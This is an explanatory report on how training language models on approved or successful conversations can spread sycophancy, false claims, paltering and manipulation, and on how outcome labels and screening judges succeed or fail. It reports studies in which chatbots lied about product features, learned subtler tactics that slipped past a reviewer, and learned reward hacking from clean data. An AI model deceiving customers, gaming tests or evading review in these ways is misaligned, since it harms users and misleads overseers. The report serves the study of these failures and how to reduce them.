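Later studies in less contrived settings found milder effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without training them further and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Models evidently respond to information about who is asking, but this doesn't show that they learned to do so from approval training. In the customer service experiment described earlier, reinforcement learning had no clear effect on lying.

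### When judges screened the data

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by having GPT-4o-mini review the training conversations. They tested a general instruction to spot harmful behaviour, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. A fourth version used the flagged conversations as examples of what not to do. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

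In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

In the booking task, screening stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often missed this subtler behaviour, even though it had access to the tool's errors and its instructions listed hiding them from the user as an example of deception.

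That substitution was possible because repeated rounds gave the model new conversations in which to find a tactic the judge would pass. Screening a fixed set of human chats once doesn't give the model that chance, but it would still leave in any tactic the judge can't recognise.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data worked worse. Even when they made up as much as 75% of it, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only a little, while benchmark scores improved. A developer relying on those benchmarks would have thought the model safer than it was.

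### Sycophancy before any approval training

Sycophancy can also appear without training on approval. Yang and colleagues tested three open model families after each stage of training. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage, as they were in their final versions. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

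One of their tests measures how readily a model validates people who ask for advice, avoids direct guidance and accepts their assumptions. The three models scored between 41% and 53% before any fine-tuning and between 75% and 84% after supervised fine-tuning. Imitation can evidently pass on a good deal of sycophancy, but much of the text these models imitated came from models that had usually been through preference training themselves, so approval may have shaped it indirectly. A developer who fine-tunes on another company's chatbot output could inherit the effects of that company's approval training without collecting any ratings.

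Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish two behaviours. Every model they tested without fine-tuning already gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the question, and more weight if a professor suggested it. Abandoning a correct answer when the user objected was largely absent before fine-tuning but present in every model after it, including two that had only supervised fine-tuning. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, models gave way to objections more often before supervised fine-tuning than after it. The two studies tested conversations differently, one with multiple-choice questions and the other with open answers marked by a language model. Models without fine-tuning are also hard to test in conversation.

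A model trained on approved support chats may have learned to flatter customers from general text or earlier fine-tuning rather than from the selection for approval. This is another reason to compare it with a copy trained on randomly chosen chats.

### Human text chosen by upvotes

Text selected by upvotes is the closest large-scale case of human text selected for approval. OpenAI built WebText, the training data for its 2019 model GPT-2, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. Some instruction datasets use highly rated forum answers. WebText is a weak test for flattery because voters were approving a link, and the author of the linked page was usually not addressing them. Forum answers are closer to a support chat because each one replies to a particular person.

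Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in 1,000 pairs of replies from Stanford Human Preferences, a collection in which two people answer the same Reddit post and one answer gets a higher score from other users. They included only pairs where the higher score was at least twice the lower one. For each model, they found a direction in its internal activity that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and recorded how far each reply moved the model along it.

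The preferred reply scored higher for sycophancy in 52.0% to 52.6% of pairs, depending on the model used for scoring. Preferred replies were slightly more sycophantic on average, and the difference was too consistent to be chance. It was between a quarter and a half as large as the difference in the preference data that developers had used to train the same models.

The measure is rough, because pushing the three models along this direction made two of them much more sycophantic but barely affected the third. The researchers also didn't train a model on the text they scored, so the small difference only measures what a filter would select.

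The result still makes sense, because most voters are bystanders. A reply that flatters the original poster does nothing for them and may irritate some. On Change My View, where the original poster does decide which replies win, positive words were also slightly rarer in winning opening replies, though posters there have asked for disagreement. Neither forum resembles a support chat in which a customer rates an agent who has just praised her.

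### From preference training to a single filter

These win rates allow a rough estimate of what one pass of filtering would do. Suppose 20% of replies flatter the user, a developer pairs replies at random, and each pair's winner goes into the training data. If a flattering reply beats a non-flattering one with probability $w$, the flattering share changes from $p$ to

$$p + p(1-p)(2w - 1)$$

The table uses the measured win rates of more agreeable or sycophantic replies. The last column assumes that a model writes new replies each round and judges' tastes stay the same.

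| Judges | Win rate | Share after one pass | Share after ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit voters | 52% | 21% | 28% |
| Community Alignment annotators | 52% | 21% | 29% |
| HH-RLHF crowdworkers | 59% | 23% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena users | 59% | 23% | 59% |

The table probably overstates the growth of flattery, since much of the agreement in these collections was deserved. Even so, one pass of selection adds at most 3 percentage points. Best-of-*k* selection and reinforcement learning apply stronger selection pressure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the number of candidates as a measure of this pressure, because more candidates let the developer select more extreme scores.

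Reinforcement learning results should predict the direction of an approval filter's effect better than its size. If customers reward flattery, both methods will favour it. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues fine-tuned only on the best conversations from each round. Similar results appeared, though more slowly and less reliably, so harmful behaviour can emerge without any training on failures. But these experiments repeatedly selected from a model's own conversations, with simulated users who rewarded harm. A single filter on human chats could not select a line such as "Sending Love!" unless some agent had used it.

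The small averages can hide larger changes in particular situations. Most support chats don't require telling the customer anything unwelcome, so an approval filter would change little in them. The warranty example does, and there the share of flattering answers rose from 10% to 25% in one pass. If only 5% of a firm's chats concern an expired warranty, and the model behaves as before in the rest, that rise adds less than one flattering answer per 100 chats, which a general test of the model's tone would almost certainly miss.

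## Would measuring a later or better outcome solve the problem?

A later outcome can stop the filter from favouring a manipulative tactic, but only if the customers who fell for the tactic do measurably worse on that outcome than other customers. A firm could count a sale only if the customer didn't cancel it or get a refund. It could also keep calls after which the customer came back, didn't complain, was still satisfied weeks later, or owned a product that met the need she described.

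### Sales that last

In the running example, sellers use the false deadline in 2,000 of 10,000 calls. They make a sale in 30% of those calls and 20% of the others. Suppose customers return 40% of what they buy under a false deadline and 10% of everything else. Lasting sales then come from 18% of calls with the deadline (30% × 0.6) and 18% of calls without it (20% × 0.9). The lift falls from 1.5 to exactly 1, so filtering no longer changes how common the deadline is. In general, with $r_T$ as the return rate for sales made with the tactic and $r_0$ as the rate for other sales,

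$$\text{lasting lift} = \text{lift} \times \frac{1 - r_T}{1 - r_0}$$

The table keeps the return rate for other sales at 10%.

| Returns of false-deadline sales | Lasting sales per 100 deadline calls | Lasting lift | Deadline's share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 1.50 | 27% |
| 20% | 24 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 30% | 21 | 1.17 | 23% |
| 40% | 18 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 50% | 15 | 0.83 | 17% |
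| 60% | 12 | 0.67 | 14% |

Even when the lift is 1, a model trained on the lasting sales uses the false deadline in 20% of calls, because the sellers used it that often. If customers return most of what they buy under the deadline, one pass of filtering reduces its use by less than a third.

Real return rates may be too low to cancel a lift of 1.5. In Tannenbaum's trial of the sales agent Javo, customers returned about 4% of orders whether or not the site had the agent. At that rate, customers would have to return 36% of false-deadline purchases, nine times the usual share, for the filter to stop favouring the tactic. Javo raised revenue after refunds and cancellations by 10%. But the trial blocked false urgency and similar tactics, and Javo had learned from earlier signs of progress, so the result doesn't show what training on lasting sales would do.

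Complaints are even rarer, at about one for every 5,000 visitors on sites without an agent, so removing the conversations that led to them would barely change the training data.

Measuring repeat business has a different weakness, because customers may return to a seller who gave them a worse deal. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment by Vahidov and Carbonneau in which language models negotiated phone plans. The models got higher prices than scripted agents did, yet customers rated them as fairer and were more inclined to return. The models may have bargained honestly, but a label based on repeat business would not have reflected the higher prices.

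Some developers look only slightly further ahead, to the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats a follow-up such as "I said YES or NO only" as evidence that the previous answer was poor, and lowers the probability of the words the complaint counts against. This catches mistakes that the user notices at once, but it would miss a false deadline, because a customer who believes the deadline has no reason to complain yet.

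### Judging with hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a later outcome directly, using conversations written by language models. The chatbots advised customers on products, restaurants or online courses. In the shopping version, the customer chose among three items and had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The chatbot could see each item's features, but the customer had to ask about them.

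A customer who rates the chatbot as the conversation ends has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Write $U(s)$ for how well things go for her if the facts are $s$. Her rating then reflects the average of $U$ over what she believes, $b$. A rating given with hindsight reflects the average over what actually happens, or over a forecast $P$ made without reading the conversation:

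$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

Suppose a television is worth +1 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and none of the three on offer has it. If the chatbot's false claim makes her 90% sure that one does, she expects buying it to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads her to buy nothing, which is worth 0. The lie therefore scores higher than honesty if she rates the chatbot immediately (0.8 against 0), but lower if she rates it after delivery (−1 against 0). Even an inaccurate forecast of the outcome need not reward lies, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

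Liang and colleagues had a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customers and judge pairs of conversations. For one set of chatbots, it judged right after the customer decided, and for the other, only after being told how the purchase had turned out, for example whether the item met the requirement. The researchers scored the real result as −1 if the customer bought an unsuitable item, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable item, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one.

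A Llama-2-7B chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on immediate judgements scored 0.97 for customer satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average real result was −0.71, which means at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight judgements instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the real result to +0.18. Simulating the outcomes with the chatbot's own small model worked nearly as well, with a real result of +0.12.

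The researchers also trained chatbots on a fixed set of preferred and rejected conversations, which is closer to filtering records. Training on immediate judgements again did harm, though less (−0.51), and using hindsight again brought the result to +0.18. Both methods used failures as well as successes, so neither shows how large an effect a filter that keeps only successes would have.

Two hundred people then tried chatbots trained by the second method. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the items, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item.

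| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly identical, so a firm that asked for a score at the end of each chat could not have told them apart. The later ratings differed clearly. If a tactic in sales calls produced the same gap in returns, a filter on lasting sales would favour it only if its initial lift were above 2.1. This comparison is optimistic because the researchers told every buyer the truth at once, while real customers often have to find it out for themselves.

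*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, measured how training on immediate satisfaction changes a chatbot's claims. The study varied the information a Llama-3-8B chatbot had about the cheapest item. When the item lacked the feature the customer wanted, the chatbot claimed the item had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The chatbot's probability estimates suggest that it had mostly stopped reporting the facts rather than become confused about them.

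Paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, also became more harmful after training. An example is praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. A reply with paltering was associated with a drop in the customer's real result of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. A search for false statements would miss paltering, but measuring a later outcome can reveal the damage even if nobody identifies how the customer was misled.

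Hindsight training may also help with tasks other than sales. Average accuracy on a set of tests for invented facts was 44% before any shopping training, 43% after training on immediate judgements and 50% after training with hindsight.

### Luck and easy customers

Even with a better label, a tactic can get credit for sales to customers who would have bought anyway. A firm can correct for this by comparing each call only with calls to the same kind of customer. One way is to weight each successful call by 1 divided by the success rate for that kind of customer. If half of warm leads and a tenth of cold leads buy, each warm sale counts as 2 and each cold sale as 10.

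Weighting works exactly in the earlier case where sellers used a useless deadline only with warm leads. Ordinary filtering raised the deadline's share of calls from 25% to 35%, and weighting returns it to 25%. Keeping the calls that did better than expected would not help, because every sale beats expectations unless it was certain, so the firm would keep the same calls as before. It could instead train on the calls of sellers whose total sales are higher than expected for their mix of leads.

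Weighting corrects only for differences the firm has recorded. Zhang and colleagues warn, for example, that matching crisis conversations by topic leaves out the texter's state of mind. They avoid much of this problem by comparing counselors within the same shift, where texters are assigned at random. The comparison stays within shifts because outcomes vary by time of day, with 75% of conversations reaching a proper close between midnight and 6 a.m. and 68% between noon and 6 p.m. A firm that routes incoming calls at random could compare its sellers the same way.

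Randomising the tactic would give a more direct answer. A firm could decide at random before each call whether the seller opens with a question about the customer's needs. But to measure the effect of the false deadline this way, it would have to order its staff to lie to randomly chosen customers.

Paster and colleagues show that imitating successes is reliable only when the result doesn't depend on chance. Averaging over many similar calls helps, because an average depends on chance much less than a single result does. An average also includes the failures that a filter would discard. In the upgrade example, the false deadline sold 10 more upgrades per 100 customers than the honest pitch but also lost 10 accounts. If a lost account costs more than an upgrade earns, the honest pitch has the better average.

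With any of these corrections, the firm learns more accurately what makes people buy, which is sometimes deception. In the earlier case where the deadline did work on cold leads, ordinary filtering lowered its share from 25% to 18%, but weighting raises it to 30%. The share of guilt appeals could rise in the same way if a fair comparison showed that they help when a conversation is going badly.

Removing noise has a similar effect. Halving the chance variation in results would double the gain from one round of filtering, according to the formula applied earlier to the political persuasion study, whether the extra persuasion came from better arguments or worse ones. Causal correction is therefore safe only with an outcome that already counts the harm. Better estimates would help to remove the deadline if the label were lasting sales and the return rate were 60%, but they would help to spread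 it if the label were "sold".

### Delay, silence and lies nobody discovers

Better outcome measures take longer to collect. A customer may return a television within a month, but someone with an unsuitable life insurance policy may not notice for decades. *RLHS* bounds how much a limited measurement window can miss. If each month counts for 10% less than the month before, a three-month window can miss up to 73% of the largest possible difference in value between two ways of advising a customer, and a twelve-month window can still miss up to 28%.

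A firm that can't wait for the later outcome could simulate it, as Liang and colleagues did. Their simulation mainly had to check a recorded fact, such as a screen's resolution. Predicting whether someone will resent having been pressured is harder. When Chen compared real and simulated customers of the matchmaking service, 18.9% of the real customers resisted after the sales agent pushed to close a deal, compared with 10.7% of the simulated ones. Telling the simulated customers that they could lose interest made them resist more, but it made eventual buyers too reluctant. Chen measured only the next reply, but a simulator that underestimates resistance during a call may also underestimate regret after it.

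Many later outcomes never reach the firm, and how it treats missing responses can determine whether the label works. Suppose it surveys all 2,200 buyers in the running example six weeks after the sale. The unhappy customers are the 40% of deadline buyers and 10% of other buyers who would have returned the product. Happy customers answer 30% of the time and unhappy ones 10%. If the firm drops only the sales with a known unhappy customer, deadline sales make up 26.7% of the data, barely below the 27.3% with no survey. If it keeps only sales with a known happy customer, their share is 20%. The stricter rule removes the deadline's advantage but leaves just 540 calls to train on. It also depends on happy customers being equally likely to answer whether or not the seller lied to them.

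Some people never learn that anything was wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found about 50 cases in which users had adopted false beliefs with the model's encouragement and apparently acted on them. Most of these users continued to hold those beliefs. In about 50 other cases, people had sent personal messages that the model drafted or coached, and they often regretted it immediately. The researchers could see only regret expressed in the same conversation, so some people may have changed their minds later. Still, a label based on regret would probably catch the bad messages more often than the false beliefs.

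The same problem applies to the false deadline, since a customer who has already bought has little reason to check the price the next morning. Suppose 70% of those who discover the lie return the product, compared with 10% of those who don't. If half discover it, the return rate is 40% and the lift is 1. If only a fifth do, the return rate is 22% and the lift is 1.3. The filter therefore favours lies that are harder to discover.

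The firm can avoid this difficulty by using its own records to check whether the product fits the need the customer described. That would expose much of the unsuitable insurance sold in India, but not a false deadline that rushed a customer into buying a suitable product, because the deadline harmed her by interfering with her decision.

### When influence changes what people want

Asking customers later also assumes that they will judge by the standards they had before the call. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study cases where people's standards change. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging better habits. Alice ends up eating badly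 and is truly content, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

In their model, a person's judgement of each step depends on her state of mind, $\theta$, which the system can change. Two obvious ways to score a whole history are by her final state of mind, $\theta_H$, and by her initial one, $\theta_0$:

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

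Here $R$ is her rating of the step in which action $a_t$ turns situation $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}$. A satisfaction survey after six months resembles the final score. A seller who convinces a customer that she needs an expensive phone to be respected gets full credit, as long as the customer still believes it when the survey arrives. The hindsight method doesn't address this, because it treats the customer's preferences as fixed.

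Scoring by the customer's initial wishes would penalise that seller, but it would also penalise one who taught her something true. A customer who asks for the cheapest car seat and learns that it fits her car badly may be glad to have paid more. People can also be wrong about what they will like. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would keep him in that life.

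Measuring a later outcome discourages some kinds of influence but encourages others. Clickbait gets a click today but loses trust later, so a later measurement counts against it. In another of the paper's examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first step at −100 and, once converted, each later one at +100, so the total is positive if three or more steps are counted. A firm that selects for years of customer loyalty could likewise favour sellers who make customers dependent on them.

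Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in all of them. Under the most cautious one, an influence is acceptable only if it is better than doing nothing by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. In some of their examples, only inaction qualifies. Such caution is less of a problem when selecting training data, because rejecting a call only removes one example. A firm could keep only sales that met the customer's original request and that she still approved of months later. But it would lose some of its best examples of honestly changing a customer's mind, including the car-seat call.

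## Does screening conversations for how the result was obtained work?

Screening conversations for manipulation removes most examples of any tactic the reviewer can recognise, and the firm gives up the sales that the tactic brought in. Tactics that resemble honest selling mostly pass the screening, and they can become more common if the firm keeps selecting its model's own successful calls for training.

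Process-based filtering selects demonstrations by how the seller got the result as well as by the result itself. A firm that already filters by outcome can add it as a second step, keeping only the calls that ended in a sale and contain no forbidden moves.

### From a written standard to a training set

The firm begins by writing the standard. "Never state a deadline that isn't in the price list" works better than "never manipulate", because two reviewers with the same price list will usually agree on how to apply the first rule.

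People or a model then apply the standard to the transcripts, either call by call or turn by turn. Turn labels are more precise, but their errors accumulate. If a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of honest turns and the firm drops every call that contains a flag, the firm keeps only 21% of honest calls with thirty seller turns ($0.95^{30}$). For the firm to keep 95% of them, the reviewer could wrongly flag no more than about one honest turn in 585.

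The firm then has to decide what to do with the flagged material. The simplest choice is to drop it. The outcome filter's training objective then gains a second condition, with $c_i = 1$ for pairs that pass the screen:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{screened}} = -\sum_{i:\, r_i = 1,\, c_i = 1} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Dropping whole calls also discards the good questions and clear explanations in them. If the firm drops only the offending turns, the model never trains on the false deadline but still learns from the rest of the call, including the lines where the seller takes payment from a customer who believes the deadline.

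An editor or a model can also rewrite the offending turn. For example, "This price ends tonight" becomes "this price will be the same tomorrow", but the customer still replies, "then I'd better order now". The new version contains no lie, but it is no longer evidence that the seller's words lead to a sale. The firm can instead keep the flagged calls and tag them, so that the model learns to tell flagged calls from the others.

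### Where the standard could come from

A standard for factual claims can be applied almost mechanically. In the simulated sales that Zaman and colleagues ran, a scripted buyer asks the model five fixed questions. A program compares each answer with a record of the product's features and defects and marks it accurate, misleading or false. Real customers don't ask fixed questions, but a firm could check any claim about price, stock or features against its own records. Flattery, guilt-tripping and repeated pushing need separate rules because they may involve no false claim.

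Firms that sell in the European Union also have to consider Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. This one covers a system only if four things are true:

- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
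- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In its non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025), the European Commission rejects the reading that the word "purposefully" exempts a firm that only selected calls by their result. It explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many instances of them, whatever the provider intended, or deceptive techniques simply because they improve its performance. This comes very close to describing outcome filtering.

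The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. A documented screen of the training calls would presumably help a firm show that it had taken such measures.

The Act is too permissive as a screening standard, however. A false deadline that makes someone buy a toaster a day early deceives her but hardly causes significant harm. Older consumer law, which the AI Act leaves in force, is stricter. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to rush a consumer's decision. A firm could copy such a list into its standard.

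### What a single screen removes

In the running example, the outcome filter keeps 2,200 calls, and 600 of them (27.3%) contain the false deadline. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of those 600 and wrongly drops 5% of the 1,600 clean calls. That leaves 120 tainted calls and 1,520 clean ones, so the deadline's share falls to 7.3%. In general,

$$\text{odds after both filters} = \text{odds in all calls} \times L \times \frac{m}{1 - f}$$

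where $L$ is the tactic's lift, $m$ is the share of tainted calls that the reviewer misses, and $f$ is the share of clean calls that the reviewer wrongly drops. Here the odds are 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.079, which is again a share of 7.3%.

Even a mediocre screen can cancel the effect of one outcome filter. With the same false-alarm rate, a reviewer who caught only 37% of the tainted calls would bring the deadline's share back to 20%, the rate among the firm's sellers. It would take a better reviewer to bring the share well below that.

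If the deadline causes the extra sales, a model that used it in 7.3% of calls would make a sale in 20.7% of all calls, compared with 22.7% without the screen. The firm would lose two sales per 100 calls, which it would have made only by lying about the deadline.

Losing the 80 clean calls is a smaller problem, unless most of them use the same honest tactic. A reviewer who reads only the transcript can't tell a real deadline from a false one. If 200 of the clean calls mention a real deadline, that reviewer would drop about 160 of them, and the model would rarely tell customers that an offer is about to end.

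The closest experiment used conversations between language models. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had one model play a seller trying to get a buyer, played by another model, to visit a house. They scored deception from 0 to 1 by how far the seller moved the buyer's beliefs from the truth.

| Training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Task score | Deception |
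|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning on the conversations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuning on a filtered set | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning to minimise deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The filter, which presumably removed the more deceptive conversations, cut deception by about a third compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and the seller did its task equally well. Reinforcement learning cut deception much further, but the task score fell by almost a quarter. Scores varied widely between conversations, so the exact differences are uncertain. Screening helped less in the customer service experiment described earlier, where training on lie-free conversations lowered lying by only 2 percentage points.

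### Repeated rounds favour what the reviewer misses

If the firm retrains its model on the model's own successful calls and screens them every time, the odds of a tactic change by the same factor in each round:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ rounds} = \text{starting odds} \times \left(\frac{L\,m}{1 - f}\right)^n$$

The tactic dies out if the factor in brackets is below 1 and spreads if it is above 1. For the false deadline, the factor is about 0.32.

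Suppose some sellers use a subtler line, "I can't promise you'll see this price tomorrow", when they know the price won't change. The line is hard to call false, so the reviewer catches it only 20% of the time. If it sells as well as the plain lie about a deadline, its factor is 1.5 × 0.8 / 0.95, or 1.26. The table starts with the plain lie in 20% of calls, the subtler line in 2% and neither in 78%. It assumes that each model fits its data perfectly and that customers keep responding as before.

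| Rounds | Plain false deadline | Subtle version | Calls the reviewer would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| 1 | 7% | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | Under 0.1% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | Almost none | 21% | 8% |
| 20 | Almost none | 73% | 16% |

After ten rounds, the model misleads customers about as often as the human staff did (21% of calls against 22%), but the reviewer flags only 8% of its calls instead of 20%. A manager who relied on the flag rate would think the problem had shrunk by more than half. Similarly, in the booking task that Williams and colleagues screened, the model stopped faking bookings but learned to talk people out of them instead.

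Studying the training records more closely would not reveal what the screening missed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. Even a complete log of prompts, responses, marks and gradients can't show which of the answers marked right are actually wrong, because the same log is compatible with more than one set of truly correct answers.

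A firm therefore needs information from outside the loop, such as its price history or reports from mystery shoppers, for each task the model performs. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how much they manipulated in each of five tasks and found almost no relationship between the rankings (an average correlation of 0.055). The models that manipulated most in debates tended to manipulate least in sales.

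### How well people and models recognise manipulation

People are poor at spotting lies without records to check. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments with 24,483 judges, who were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges identified 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies.

Language models do better at noticing unrequested sales pitches, which is easier than noticing dishonest ones. Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, asked models to sort 630 model-written chats by whether the chatbot recommended a product on request, recommended one unasked, or recommended nothing. GPT-4 was right 65% of the time with only the definitions and 86% with the definitions and one example of each kind. A model small enough to run on a customer's own device reached 79% after training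 on such chats.

Google DeepMind's judge of manipulative replies, described earlier, did well on clear examples and poorly on difficult ones. The next table applies such error rates to the firm's 2,200 successful calls, assuming that the models make errors equally often on tainted and clean calls.

| Reviewer | Tainted calls caught | Clean calls lost | Deadline's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
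| No screen | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| DeepMind's judge, clear cases | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-4 with examples, as on sales pitches | 86% | 14% | 6% |
| DeepMind's judge, difficult cases | 57% | 43% | 22% |
| People without records | 47% | 39% | 25% |

In the last two rows, the firm discards about two fifths of its honest calls and removes very little deception. Better information would help more than adding reviewers of the same kind, because someone with the price list can check a deadline in seconds.

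Even accurate fact-checking misses paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a light laptop with a touchscreen and a long battery life. The laptop on offer has none of these. When she asks about the screen, the agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel", and when she asks about weight, it says the laptop fits easily into a backpack. She ends up believing the laptop has everything she wanted. Two measures asked a model to judge how deceptive each statement was, and both scored the conversation at zero.

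The score in their house-viewing experiment, belief misalignment, avoids this problem:

$$\text{misalignment} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\right)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the customer's beliefs before the conversation and after $n$ turns by the agent, and the double bars add up the differences. The result is positive when the agent has left the customer further from the truth.

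Twenty people rated 60 model-written conversations for deception. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.61 with a count of false statements. But measuring belief misalignment requires a full list of the relevant facts, and another model has to guess what the customer believes. It also doesn't detect the use of guilt or nagging, which can work on someone whose beliefs are accurate.

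Models may already be moving towards the tactics that are hardest to catch. Yue and colleagues had GPT-4o score 13,000 conversations by 13 models for fifteen manipulation strategies. Two blatant strategies, flatly denying facts and doubling down on a denial, never appeared. Sycophantic feedback was among the most common, and vagueness and reframing the user's view of events were more common than outright fabrication. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training punishes the blatant strategies and leaves the subtle ones in place. GPT-4o also read the models' written reasoning. Recordings of human salespeople don't include their reasoning, so a screen of real calls would have less evidence to use.

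### When clean examples still teach the behaviour

A model can learn to misbehave from data in which every final result is honest. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. Adding a special case just to pass the wrong test, which an honest solution would fail, is a form of reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task properly.

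The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and it did so 28% of the time. They then generated ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model and their own reading to remove any remaining cheats. This left 146 examples.

Fine-tuning the model on these examples with the instruction removed made it cheat significantly more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. It cheated nearly as much as a model trained only on cheating solutions with the instruction left in. Training on the honest examples with the instruction left in reduced cheating, as expected.

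The most likely explanation is that the examples included the model's reasoning. Every solution was honest, but the model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. Without the instruction, the model was learning to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to.

The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, removing the instruction still led to more cheating than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and did not try removing the reasoning. They think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

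Sales calls could still produce a version of this effect. Suppose a manager orders the staff to close every call the same day. In the honest calls, sellers may then keep hurrying customers with questions such as "What would it take for you to sign today?" These calls would pass a screen for invented deadlines. The transcripts don't include the manager's order, so a model trained on them would learn to hurry customers by default. The effect would probably be weaker than in the coding experiment because transcripts don't record what sellers were thinking. It could be stronger if the firm has a model write reasoning for each turn.

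*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, describes how a model can pass a trait to another model through training data, in a way that no reviewer could detect by reading. The researchers gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers also used numbers from a model that earlier training had made broadly harmful, after removing those with sinister associations. The copy trained on them still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions.

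This works only if the two models start from the same or nearly the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training one to imitate the other's output on any subject then makes it more like the other in general. Human sellers share no weights with a language model, so this mechanism can't pass deceit from their calls to the model. It could operate if a related model with bad habits rewrites the transcripts, or from the second round of filtering onwards, when the firm trains on calls made by its own model.

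### Approving the steps

Researchers have compared feedback on results with feedback on steps in mathematics for several years. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that the two kinds produced about the same number of right answers. But models trained only on final answers more often reached them through faulty reasoning, unless they were guided by a reward model that had learned to approximate step-by-step feedback.

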